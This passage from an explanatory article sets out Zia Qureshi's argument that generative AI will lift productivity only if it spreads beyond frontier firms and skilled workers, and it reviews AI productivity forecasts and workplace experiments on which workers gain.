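# Zia Qureshi on generative AI's productivity promise and the risk of uneven gains

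## Qureshi's argument: AI must spread widely to deliver growth

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. Many economists expect it to raise productivity but disagree about how large the gain will be and who will receive it. Zia Qureshi, an economist at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, argues that the two questions are linked, because a new technology adds little to growth if only a few firms and a well-trained minority of workers can use it well. Before joining Brookings, Qureshi spent 35 years at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and his last post at the Bank was director of development economics, according to his Brookings biography. He holds a doctorate from Oxford and has edited or co-edited three books on technology and growth.

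Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that does not come from added inputs. A bakery that buys a second oven may raise its labour productivity, because each hour of work yields more bread. Its TFP rises only if it gets more out of its ovens and bakers together, for example by planning the day's baking better.

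A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026), economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in this class and expect it to raise labour productivity growth. Qureshi's worry concerns the first part of the definition, wide use. He writes about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it well, across firms, workers and countries. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* distinguishes how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. A company that buys every employee a chatbot subscription but changes nothing else has adopted AI, but its work has barely changed.

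### From digital technology to AI

Qureshi developed the argument before generative AI reached a mass public. *Technology, growth, and inequality* (Qureshi, 2021) covered software, mobile phones, digital platforms and robots, with AI as one of the newer technologies. He wanted to explain why productivity growth had slowed despite all this new technology. In the United States, his clearest case, labour productivity had grown over the previous ten years at less than half the rate of the decade before the slowdown began in the early 2000s. The richest tenth's share of national income there had risen from 35% in the early 1980s to 47%.

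Part of the slowdown could be a measurement error if official statistics miss much of the value of digital products. Qureshi accepts that the statistics have gaps but, drawing on earlier work with Kemal Derviş, he holds that the slowdown remains after researchers allow for them.

The 2021 paper's one estimate of what technology might add comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, which estimated in 2018 that digital technologies could supply two-thirds or more of potential productivity growth over the following decade. That figure covers digital technology as a whole, so it doesn't show how much generative AI might add. It is also a share of potential growth, and Qureshi argues that economies were falling well short of their potential.

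In May 2022 Qureshi edited *An Inclusive Future?*, by Autor, Basu and colleagues, and wrote its overview chapter. He kept the 2021 diagnosis, in places word for word, but opened with inequality instead of productivity and wrote much more about poorer countries.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Qureshi had to account for a changed technology in the next version of his argument. It appeared in *Harnessing Technology for Inclusive Prosperity* (2024), a book he edited with Brahima Coulibaly, who directs the global economy programme at Brookings. The two summarised the book in a Brookings essay, *Turning technology into a catalyst for shared prosperity*.

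Generative AI changed the framing of Qureshi's argument more than its reasoning. In 2021 he wrote that a group of innovations, from machine learning to internet-connected devices, could take the digital revolution "to a whole new level". In 2024 he and Coulibaly applied the same phrase to AI alone. Their essay does not mention the COVID-19 pandemic, which Qureshi had earlier treated as the main accelerator of digital change. It adds AI governance to the tasks that countries must take on together, but otherwise gives the same causes and remedies.

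The essay refers to "AI" throughout, without singling out generative AI, and does not forecast its effect on productivity. At the book's launch in July 2024, Coulibaly said it was possible that AI would reverse the productivity slowdown, but that this was "yet to be seen" (transcript, Brookings, *Putting Technology to Work for Inclusive Prosperity*, 2024).

Qureshi has since written about broader matters. Qureshi and Jeong (2024), in *New Global Dynamics*, discuss technology alongside geopolitics and climate change. Two essays he wrote with Coulibaly, *Rethinking multilateralism for a new era* (22 September 2025) and *The world is changing, multilateralism must too* (14 October 2025), both listed under Brookings' *International financial institutions*, are about cooperation between states. His argument was therefore based on earlier technologies, and whether it also applies to generative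 AI depends on evidence that did not exist when he developed it.

### How a new technology can fail to raise growth

Qureshi's argument starts with frontier firms, the most productive firms in an industry. He uses figures from the economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, who define them as the top 5% of firms by labour productivity in each industry. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, labour productivity in these firms rose by around 45% in the fifteen years from 2000, or about 2.5% a year. In all other firms it rose by well under 10%, or less than 0.7% a year.

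Qureshi explains the lead partly by the economics of digital products. Software is expensive to write but nearly free to copy, which favours firms that already have many customers. A platform becomes more useful as more people join, and a firm with many users also collects more data. In the 2024 essay he and Coulibaly equate the leaders with "the big tech". That description is too narrow for the statistics, which count the top 5% of firms in each industry and so include many that are not technology companies.

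Firms can close a productivity gap by copying what works at more productive rivals, hiring away the people who know how to do it, or buying the same equipment. Qureshi argues that this process has weakened. Where competition is limited, lagging firms face less pressure to catch up and new firms find it harder to enter. Large firms have accumulated patents and, according to research he cites, use them strategically to keep knowledge from spreading. About a quarter of workers in OECD countries also report a mismatch between their skills and those their job requires, and the people who can work well with new technology are concentrated in the firms that already lead.

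A hypothetical example shows how this holds back a whole economy. Suppose frontier firms produce 20% of output and their productivity grows by 4% a year, while productivity in the remaining firms, which produce 80%, grows by 0.5%. With fixed output shares, total growth is 0.2 × 4% plus 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.2% a year. If the technology spreads and the other firms reach 2%, half the frontier firms' rate, total growth doubles to 2.4% because these firms make up most of the economy. Without any diffusion, the frontier firms would have to grow by 10% a year to produce the same result.

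Qureshi reports that US markets have become more concentrated since the 1980s, with the four largest companies in every major sector taking a larger share of sales. The increase was sharpest in sectors that use digital technology intensively. By one estimate he cites, rents, meaning profits beyond what a competitive market would allow, rose from a negligible share of US national income in the 1980s to about a fifth by the mid-2010s. The share of US firms that were no more than five years old fell from about half to a third.

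Concentration results from weak diffusion and, in Qureshi's account, weakens diffusion further, because dominant firms can buy potential rivals or shut them out. Facebook alone bought more than 70 companies in roughly fifteen years. This loop is the hardest part of the argument to prove. The studies behind it compare many industries and countries and find that weaker competition goes together with weaker diffusion and slower productivity growth. But a technology that requires huge investments in data and software might both produce large firms and be hard to copy, whatever the antitrust authorities did. Qureshi blames both the technology and "failures in competition policy". The right remedies depend heavily on how much each contributes, because stricter merger control does little to spread a technology that small firms could not use anyway.

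According to the Brookings article on growth and fairness, competition regulators have warned that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, could strengthen a few firms' control over computing power, cloud services and data.

The last link in Qureshi's argument is income, where he describes three shifts that he also sets out in Brookings' *Rising inequality*. Wages become more unequal as employers want fewer people for routine work and more with advanced skills. Income moves from workers to owners of capital. Capital income itself becomes more unequal because the rents go to a small number of dominant firms. Economists measure the second shift by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Qureshi reports that workers' share of income in the US nonfarm business sector fell from the mid-60s in percent around 2000 to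 the mid-50s around 2015.

Pay figures show two of these shifts. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, US labour productivity rose by about 75%, while average compensation, adjusted for inflation, rose by only about 50%. The median worker's compensation rose by less than 15%, so most of the gain in average pay went to people higher up the pay scale.

Concentration also lowers the labour share. Dominant firms typically pay out a smaller part of their income in wages, so the national share falls as they grow, even if no single firm changes the share it pays. Qureshi adds that large employers can hold wages down where workers have few alternatives, and that unions and minimum wages have weakened considerably. Citing the International Monetary Fund, he attributes about half of the fall in the labour share in advanced economies to technology and about a quarter to global integration.

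AI could affect a wider range of skills than earlier automation, which mostly replaced routine work in the middle of the pay scale, such as clerical jobs and repetitive production. Qureshi wrote in 2021 that AI will also threaten some higher-level skills, but in 2022 and 2024 he wrote only that it could. He expects AI to take over single tasks in skilled occupations, whereas earlier machines took over entire jobs that required less skill. He also expects highly skilled workers to adjust more easily. These predictions are uncertain because AI is still changing, but experiments with generative AI can test part of them by measuring whether novices or experts gain more.

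### Why he calls inequality a growth problem

Qureshi argues that slow growth and rising inequality in the digital economy have a common source, because only a small group of firms and workers can use new technology well. Expanding that group would raise output in the firms that lag and also raise their workers' pay. He therefore rejects, for the digital economy, the trade-off that economists often assume between growth and equality, in which a government taxes the productive part of the economy to help the rest and accepts somewhat slower growth. Coulibaly and Qureshi write in the Brookings essay that fighting inequality "is not only a distributional issue; it is also a growth issue".

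The growth argument applies only to measures against inequality that also help more firms and workers use AI, and it has to be made for each measure separately. A cash transfer from shareholders to low-paid workers, for example, would make incomes more equal but would not spread the technology.

An economy can also grow faster without diffusion. If the frontier firms in the invented economy expand from 20% to 40% of output while every growth rate stays as it was at the start, total growth rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, because more of the economy is now in the fast-growing firms. Some concentration may work this way, with better firms winning customers from worse ones. Qureshi would have to reply that much of the real concentration reflects market power instead, and his evidence for this is rising rents and the shortage of young firms. Even where better firms win fairly, his account predicts that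 the labour share will fall as they grow, so an economy might grow faster without the gains being widely shared.

He also argues that large and lasting increases in inequality feed political polarisation and weaken trust in public institutions, and that history suggests they "can end up badly".

### What he wants governments to do

Qureshi groups most of his proposals under predistribution, a term the political scientist Jacob Hacker coined in 2011. It means policies that make market incomes more equal before taxes and transfers, such as competition policy and training. Qureshi lists the policy areas in a single sentence of the 2024 essay and explains them in more detail in the 2021 paper and in the overview for Autor and colleagues.

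Competition policy comes first in Qureshi's lists. He wants stricter control of mergers, including those between firms that do not compete directly, and rules on who may use data and whether customers can take theirs to another provider. Both would make it easier for smaller firms to enter a market and get what they need to compete. The obvious objection is that a tougher regime might slow down frontier firms, which invest because they expect large profits. In the invented economy, the total would still rise in the short run, from 1.2% to 2.2%, if the other firms reached 2% and the leaders dropped from 4% to 3%. The objection has more force over a longer period, because firms that lag behind can only adopt what somebody has invented.

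Qureshi would keep long patents for medicines, which take years of costly testing, but he questions whether digital inventions need them, since these develop quickly and build on one another. Shorter or narrower protection would let other firms use an idea sooner. He also wants more public money for research. US public spending on research and development fell from 1.2% of GDP in the early 1980s to about half that. Public funding could help small firms finance innovation and steer research towards technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them for little gain.

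AI cannot spread to firms and workers without fast internet connections. Qureshi cites an estimate that most sectors of the US economy are less than 15% as digitalised as the leading ones. Investment in broadband and basic digital skills would help AI spread more widely.

Training gives lagging firms the staff they need to adopt new tools and improves workers' chances of better pay. Qureshi points out that people with the fewest skills usually have the hardest time getting retrained. One of his proposals is a personal account in which workers build up rights to training and keep them when they change jobs. France and Singapore have introduced such accounts.

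Labour policy is mostly about sharing the gains. Minimum wages and collective bargaining would help workers obtain more of what dominant firms earn. Better unemployment insurance and portable pensions and health cover would protect people whose jobs disappear. These protections may also help AI spread a little, if they make it less risky for workers to leave a declining firm for a growing one.

Qureshi considers higher taxes on income and wealth necessary to redistribute gains after the market has distributed them, but not enough. He also wants to remove a tax bias towards capital that influences what firms choose to invent and buy. According to research he cites by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, the effective US tax rate in the 2010s was 25.5% to 33.5% on labour and only 5% to 10% on capital. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive,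 simply because the machine is taxed less. Removing the bias would discourage what Qureshi, following Acemoglu and Restrepo, calls "excessive automation".

The policy section of the 2021 paper doesn't estimate how much growth any of these measures would add. The agenda depends on the paper's diagnosis of what slows diffusion, so a reader who doubts that weak competition is the cause will find the first item much less persuasive than training or broadband.

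### Developing economies

Qureshi, who spent years at the World Bank, applies the same reasoning to gaps between countries. Since around 1980, inequality has risen within most large economies but fallen between countries, because China, India and others grew faster than the rich world. They did so largely by using plentiful low-wage labour to make goods for export. As one country's wages rose, simple production moved to the next poorer one.

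Automation threatens this route. If a machine can do the simple work, low wages give little advantage, and a company has less reason to move production abroad or may even bring it home. Qureshi adds that work that rising Chinese wages would otherwise have pushed to poorer countries may stay in China, in automated factories. Exporters in developing countries have to buy the same labour-saving machinery to keep up with foreign competitors, so they hire fewer people. Most of the workforce remains in small firms with low productivity, many of them informal. The frontier problem therefore recurs within poorer economies, where a few exporters are modern and the technology has hardly reached most other firms.

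The economist Dani Rodrik, in a chapter of the 2022 report, concludes that poorer countries will probably catch up more slowly than before. Qureshi accepts this risk but does not treat the outcome as settled. When he moderated the 2024 launch, he asked Victoria Kwakwa, the World Bank's vice president for Eastern and Southern Africa, about the shrinking advantage of low wages, and he called some African examples promising. The examples in his written work include mobile banking, which brought large populations into the financial system, and services that firms can sell abroad over the internet. Poor countries need digital infrastructure and skills to take these opportunities. Qureshi also wants them to do more of their own research, so that they can adapt technology from rich countries to economies where less-skilled labour is abundant and capital is scarce.

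## Forecasts: how much productivity could generative AI add?

Qureshi's warning about diffusion matters most if AI can raise productivity a lot. Neither his 2021 paper nor his 2024 essay with Coulibaly cites an estimate for generative AI, so the figures here come from other economists, whose estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The most cautious expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual US productivity growth, while optimists expect one point or more.

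### From single tasks to the whole economy

Most forecasters treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. They estimate which tasks AI can make cheaper and by how much, then weight the savings by each task's importance. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whose research on automation and taxes Qureshi cites, writes in Project Syndicate that the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is the share of tasks that firms automate multiplied by the average cost saving. If AI affects a tenth of economic activity and makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%.

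Acemoglu applied the rule in a 2024 paper and explained his inputs in an interview in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs research report (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). He began with a study that found about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or help with them. A second study, on computer vision, suggested that only 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He used a labour cost saving of 27%, the average from two trials with workers. He left out a third trial, which found a saving of 56%, because it involved a very simple programming job.

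Wages are only part of a task's cost. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which repeats the exercise with newer models, puts labour at 57% of costs. The full calculation is then 19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57%, or 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's own figure is slightly lower, at 0.66%. He reduces it to 0.53% because many exposed tasks are harder to learn than the ones in the trials. He expects GDP to rise by more, about 0.9%, because firms that automate also invest.

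Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 25% instead of 19.9% | 0.9% |
| Saving in labour costs | 36% instead of 27% | 0.9% |
| Saving in labour costs | 90% instead of 27% | 2.3% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 50% instead of 23% | 1.5% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 100% instead of 23% | 3.1% |

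Even if better AI cut the labour cost of the affected tasks to zero, the total gain would be only 2.6%, because firms would still use it for just 4.6% of tasks. The 23% figure affects the result most but has the weakest basis, since it comes from systems that analyse images, whose costs may be very different from those of a chatbot.

Two later recalculations get much higher results. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects that the time workers need for a task will fall by 8% a year as models improve. It multiplies the 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI by a productivity effect of 175.1% and by the 57% labour share, for a gain of almost 20%. But it counts every exposed task as automated, leaving out the estimate that only 23% of them are worth automating. It also seems to use a rise in output per hour where the formula needs a cost saving. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour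 saves about 64% of the time on each task. With that saving, the gain is about 7%, or 1.7% if only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating.

*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06 points a year with estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 points based on how people use Anthropic's models. Adhikari attributes the gap to speed, because laboratory experiments find that AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. The usage data probably overstate the average speed-up, since people bring AI the tasks it does well. By the arithmetic above, a tenfold speed-up gives only about 0.2 points a year. To reach 0.7 points, firms would also have to use AI for around 70% of the exposed tasks.

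### Why Goldman Sachs arrived at 15%

In the best-known optimistic forecast, from 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks in advanced economies and eventually make US labour productivity 15% higher than it would otherwise be. Comparing that 15% with Acemoglu's 0.53% exaggerates the disagreement, because the two figures measure different things.

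Labour productivity rises by more than TFP when firms also give each worker more capital. Briggs attributes 9.2% of the 15% gain to TFP and the rest to added capital. Goldman's estimate is therefore about 17 times Acemoglu's when both are measured as TFP, rather than 28 times. For GDP by 2034, Goldman's estimate is 6.1% and Acemoglu's is 0.9%, a ratio of about seven. This ratio is smaller because Goldman expects many firms to still be adopting AI in 2034, while its 9.2% and 15% estimates assume adoption is complete.

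The 15% is also an increase in the level of productivity. If firms take ten years to adopt AI, productivity grows about 1.5 points a year faster during that time, and then growth returns to its earlier pace. Goldman's sensitivity test puts the yearly gain at 0.7 points if adoption takes twenty years and 0.5 if it takes thirty. When Goldman revised its published forecast, it added only 0.4 points to US growth by 2034, because it had already allowed for some innovation, expected AI spending to displace other investment, and expected productivity growth to slow without AI.

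The remaining differences are about assumptions. In Briggs's reconciliation of the two TFP estimates, about half of the 8.7-point gap comes from Acemoglu's limit on which tasks are worth automating. Another 2.4 points come from gains that Acemoglu leaves out, which arise when workers who lose tasks to AI move to new ones. Briggs points out that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answers that the creation of new work is "not a law of nature". The historical record favours Briggs over several decades, but it is much weaker evidence about a single decade. Acemoglu thinks they disagree more about timing than about what the technology can ultimately do.

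### Would faster growth last?

An invention such as the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has it. Afterwards, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings working paper, contrasts this with two kinds of invention with longer-lasting effects. The electric dynamo was a general-purpose technology, which kept leading to new products and new ways to organise factories. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, meaning it made research more productive.

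Baily, Byrne and colleagues test generative AI against both in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, follow-on inventions are the easiest to find. They include ChatGPT's conversational interface, assistants inside office software and agents that edit and test code on their own.

To assess how much generative AI is improving, Baily and colleagues look at costs. They exclude gains that developers achieve only by spending more, because labour productivity rises only if the same money buys more. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. A graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 delivered about fifty times the computing power of a $349 chip from 2007. Nvidia's 2024 chip design roughly quadrupled the amount of text a model could process for about the same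 electricity.

The case is weakest on widespread adoption, the part that matters most to Qureshi. Programmers adopted generative AI quickly, but Baily and colleagues found that companies in healthcare, finance and electricity were still experimenting, held back by regulation, skill shortages and cost. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that had been digital from the start and had less to reorganise. Qureshi's account of frontier firms suggests the same pattern.

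For research, they look at whether generative AI improves observation, analysis, communication and organisation. It can fill gaps in imperfect images, for example, or simulate a factory so that engineers run fewer physical tests. Scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of employment, and since 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. These figures show that researchers use the technology, but they don't measure whether discoveries come faster. The paper also cites a rise in AI patents, but this is weaker evidence, because most of the rise came in 2018 and 2019 and patents on AI don't show that AI helps people invent other things.

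Faster research would lead to lasting growth because each new idea could raise productivity across many firms. Acemoglu leaves most of this out because he doubts that AI will transform science within ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post named after his paper, objects that his estimate is misleading if large gains arrive in years ten to fifteen. Theorists disagree about how large these gains could be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Jones and Tonetti, in which the tasks that AI does not speed up hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

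Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI probably passes both tests, but they caution that earlier digital technology has supported productivity growth for decades and its effect may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before growth could rise above its recent rate.

### Why the gains may come late

A company that adopts AI has to redesign jobs, clean up its data and train its staff. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to this for a year. Its sales fall while its wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops. The firm has gained a better way of working, but official statistics largely miss this kind of investment. When the new system starts to produce results, productivity rises above its old level. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

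Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs looked for such a curve in the spread of computers across US industries. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that Peng found a modest drag for the first four years and no statistically significant gain until the eighth. The effect peaked in year twelve at about 0.6 points a year, less than half of what Goldman expects from AI over a ten-year adoption period. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

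Each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment in software, data and reorganisation. The industries that invested most in redesigning their work gained the most, and they were often neither the earliest adopters nor the biggest buyers of equipment. This supports the Brookings article on growth and fairness, which distinguishes adopting AI from changing how people work. Peng finds that companies are now buying AI hardware faster than they bought computers, but seem to be reorganising more slowly than they did in the 1990s.

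The timetable is based on one earlier technology. AI might spread faster because most offices already have computers and internet connections. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's view that the US has already entered the curve's "harvest phase". The J-curve is also hard to disprove in the early years, because productivity would be flat whether the gains were still coming or would never come.

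### Forecasts in 2026

Parts of the 2023 and 2024 forecasts now look dated. Brookings' *Machines of mind*, from 2023, predicted a dramatic rise in productivity on the grounds that information and knowledge work dominates the US economy, but hardly any company had used the technology for long by then. Acemoglu was cautious partly because the models of the time were limited. He doubted that more data and computing power would improve them quickly, and he expected AI to help much less with complex work than with simple coding. AI agents now carry out long programming jobs, so his reason for leaving out the 56% saving no longer holds. His view that AI would change science little within ten years is also much harder to defend now.

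Costs have also kept falling since 2024, which makes more tasks worth automating and undermines the 23% estimate. But cheaper AI does not reduce the cost of redesigning a hospital's procedures or retraining its staff. Acemoglu's low total could still be roughly right for the early years if firms are slow to reorganise, even though two of his inputs are out of date.

Some newer forecasts explicitly account for the pace of adoption. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with a timeline based on the spread of earlier technologies. Goldman has remained optimistic. In June 2026 its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI could provide a significant boost over the coming decade, according to The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth* (2026).

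The same month, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) set out three scenarios. Without AI, global TFP would grow by about 0.8% a year. The most modest scenario adds 0.6 percentage points, the midpoint of published estimates, and a more optimistic one adds one point. In the third, AI raises TFP growth to 2.7% a year, matching the best ten-year performance any economy has recorded. For comparison, the Bank cites estimates that electrification added about 0.9 points a year in Europe and that computers and communications technology added about 0.5.

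Only the third scenario would lift the world economy's potential growth above its 2000s average of 3.6% a year. Kenworthy and Papagianni of the World Bank stress that even if every country gained an extra 0.6 points, potential growth would remain far below that average. The midpoint is also uncertain because it averages studies that disagree about the share of tasks AI will affect. Estimates for the United States alone range from 5% to 15%.

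The Bank assumes the same productivity gain for rich and poor countries, so it calls its scenarios upper bounds. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity and account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. The few studies that cover developing economies generally forecast much smaller gains there, in line with Qureshi's argument about digital infrastructure and skills.

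### Diffusion as an assumption

These forecasts support Qureshi's view that AI's potential is considerable if firms come to use it for most of the tasks it can do, but they don't predict whether firms will. Acemoglu takes his limit on adoption from a study of computer vision, Goldman assumes adoption will take a certain number of years, and the World Bank leaves the adoption process out of its scenarios. None of them derives the speed of adoption from competition, skills or patents, which Qureshi considers decisive, so their models can't show whether his policies would work.

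In the invented economy from the previous section, frontier firms produce 20% of output. If only those firms used AI for every exposed task, with Acemoglu's cost savings, TFP in the whole economy would rise by about 0.6% over ten years, close to his own estimate. If all firms did so, it would rise by 3.1%. The formula doesn't show who would receive the gain, because a cost saving adds the same amount to TFP whether it ends up in wages, lower prices or the profits of the company that sells the AI.

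## Experiments: which workers gain from generative AI?

Qureshi argues that digital technology has favoured workers with advanced skills, but he is uncertain how AI will affect the demand for skills. Researchers can test part of this question by giving some workers an AI tool and comparing them with workers who don't have it. In most of these studies the least skilled gain most, which is more encouraging than Qureshi's account of earlier technology would suggest. But the studies usually compare people in the same job, while Qureshi is concerned with the whole economy.

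### A tool trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American small-business owners by text chat. The AI tool, which used one of OpenAI's GPT models, read each conversation and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore.

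The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people could train the agents. Managers decided who went first, so the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers therefore compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change among colleagues who did not have it at the time.

Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour, or 0.3 more than their starting level of about two. A comparison that ignored lasting differences between agents gave 24%, partly because stronger agents were more likely to get the tool. Managers could also have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, and only random assignment would fully rule that out. The company ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, and those who received the tool improved by similar amounts, but the researchers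 could not identify the pilot's control group.

The gains varied widely among agents. With the tool, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute novices' larger gains to how the developer trained the tool. The training data were past conversations, labelled by how well they had gone and whether the agent was a top performer, so the tool's suggestions resembled what a good agent would write. These gave novices new ideas but mostly repeated what experts already did. The chat records fit this explanation, since weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Even when the software broke down and offered no suggestions, agents worked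 faster than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

In Qureshi's terms, this is diffusion inside a single company. Within weeks, the tool gave new staff know-how that normally spreads through coaching or years of practice. It is less clear that such a tool would help a lagging firm catch up with a leading one, because a firm with few excellent agents has few good conversations to train it on.

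### Randomised trials with less experienced workers

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool for four weeks in early 2024. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for 5,940 agents, all in the job for less than a year. Customer ratings rose by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest.

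Some of the narrowing therefore came from good agents getting worse. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once. When the best agents used the tool, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well, but their evidence is only suggestive.

Workplace trials provide little evidence about how AI's benefits vary with education, because employers hire people with similar qualifications for the same job. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, from people who had only finished secondary school to university graduates. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to work through several documents, find the cause and write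 a reply. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI must favour the highly educated, but it comes from one task of about 20 minutes that required no specialist knowledge, with the assistant built into the page.

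The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but they still trailed more educated users by 0.20 standard deviations. Most of the improvement depended on having the tool. Those who did best afterwards had used the assistant heavily and put effort into the task themselves.

AI can also get in the way of learning. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. A worker who needs the tool for every task is in a weaker position than one who has learned from it, particularly if the employer could use the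 tool without the worker.

### How common is the pattern?

Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the results of 45 studies in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*. Their preferred estimate is that AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%. If that gain came entirely from working faster, it would cut the time a task takes by about 15%, well below the 27% in Acemoglu's forecast, which he based partly on the customer-support study.

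The 17% estimate is uncertain because researchers may be more likely to publish striking results. One standard correction for this cuts the estimate to 7%, while another leaves it unchanged. The gains also appear larger for the amount of work (about 22%) than for its quality (8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

Only 26 of the papers report who benefited most. Less skilled or less experienced people gained most in 16 of them. In six, the result depended on the measure, and in the other four, the best performers gained most or everyone gained about equally.

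One exception that matters for developing countries is a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The treatment group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. According to Imas, average revenue and profit did not change significantly, but businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15% and weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. The results may differ from those in customer support because a support agent gets a reply that is nearly ready to send, whereas a shopkeeper gets general advice and has to judge which parts suit the shop.

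Judgement of this kind also mattered in a trial that Anand and Idan (2026) report in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. Participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill in getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made results more equal. The findings give some support to Qureshi's case for training, though the useful training may be quite different from a longer formal education.

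### Experienced programmers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested programmers at the top of the skill range. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

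The result fits the small or negative effects for top customer-support agents. But the trial included no novices, so it can't show that they would have done better on the same code. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, and the projects were unusually demanding, with strict quality standards and over a million lines of code on average.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February follow-up, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but their ranges include the possibility of no effect.

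METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell by how much. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools used on difficult code that the programmers knew well, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the effect of AI on experts today.

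Newer tools may also have reduced novices' advantage. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one software company up to April 2026, by which time AI wrote most of the code, and found similar gains at all levels of seniority. This is weaker evidence than a trial because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which experienced people gained most. When an AI agent writes whole programs, the scarce skills may be knowing what to ask for and spotting errors in the result, and experience helps with both.

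### Smaller gaps within jobs, larger gaps between them

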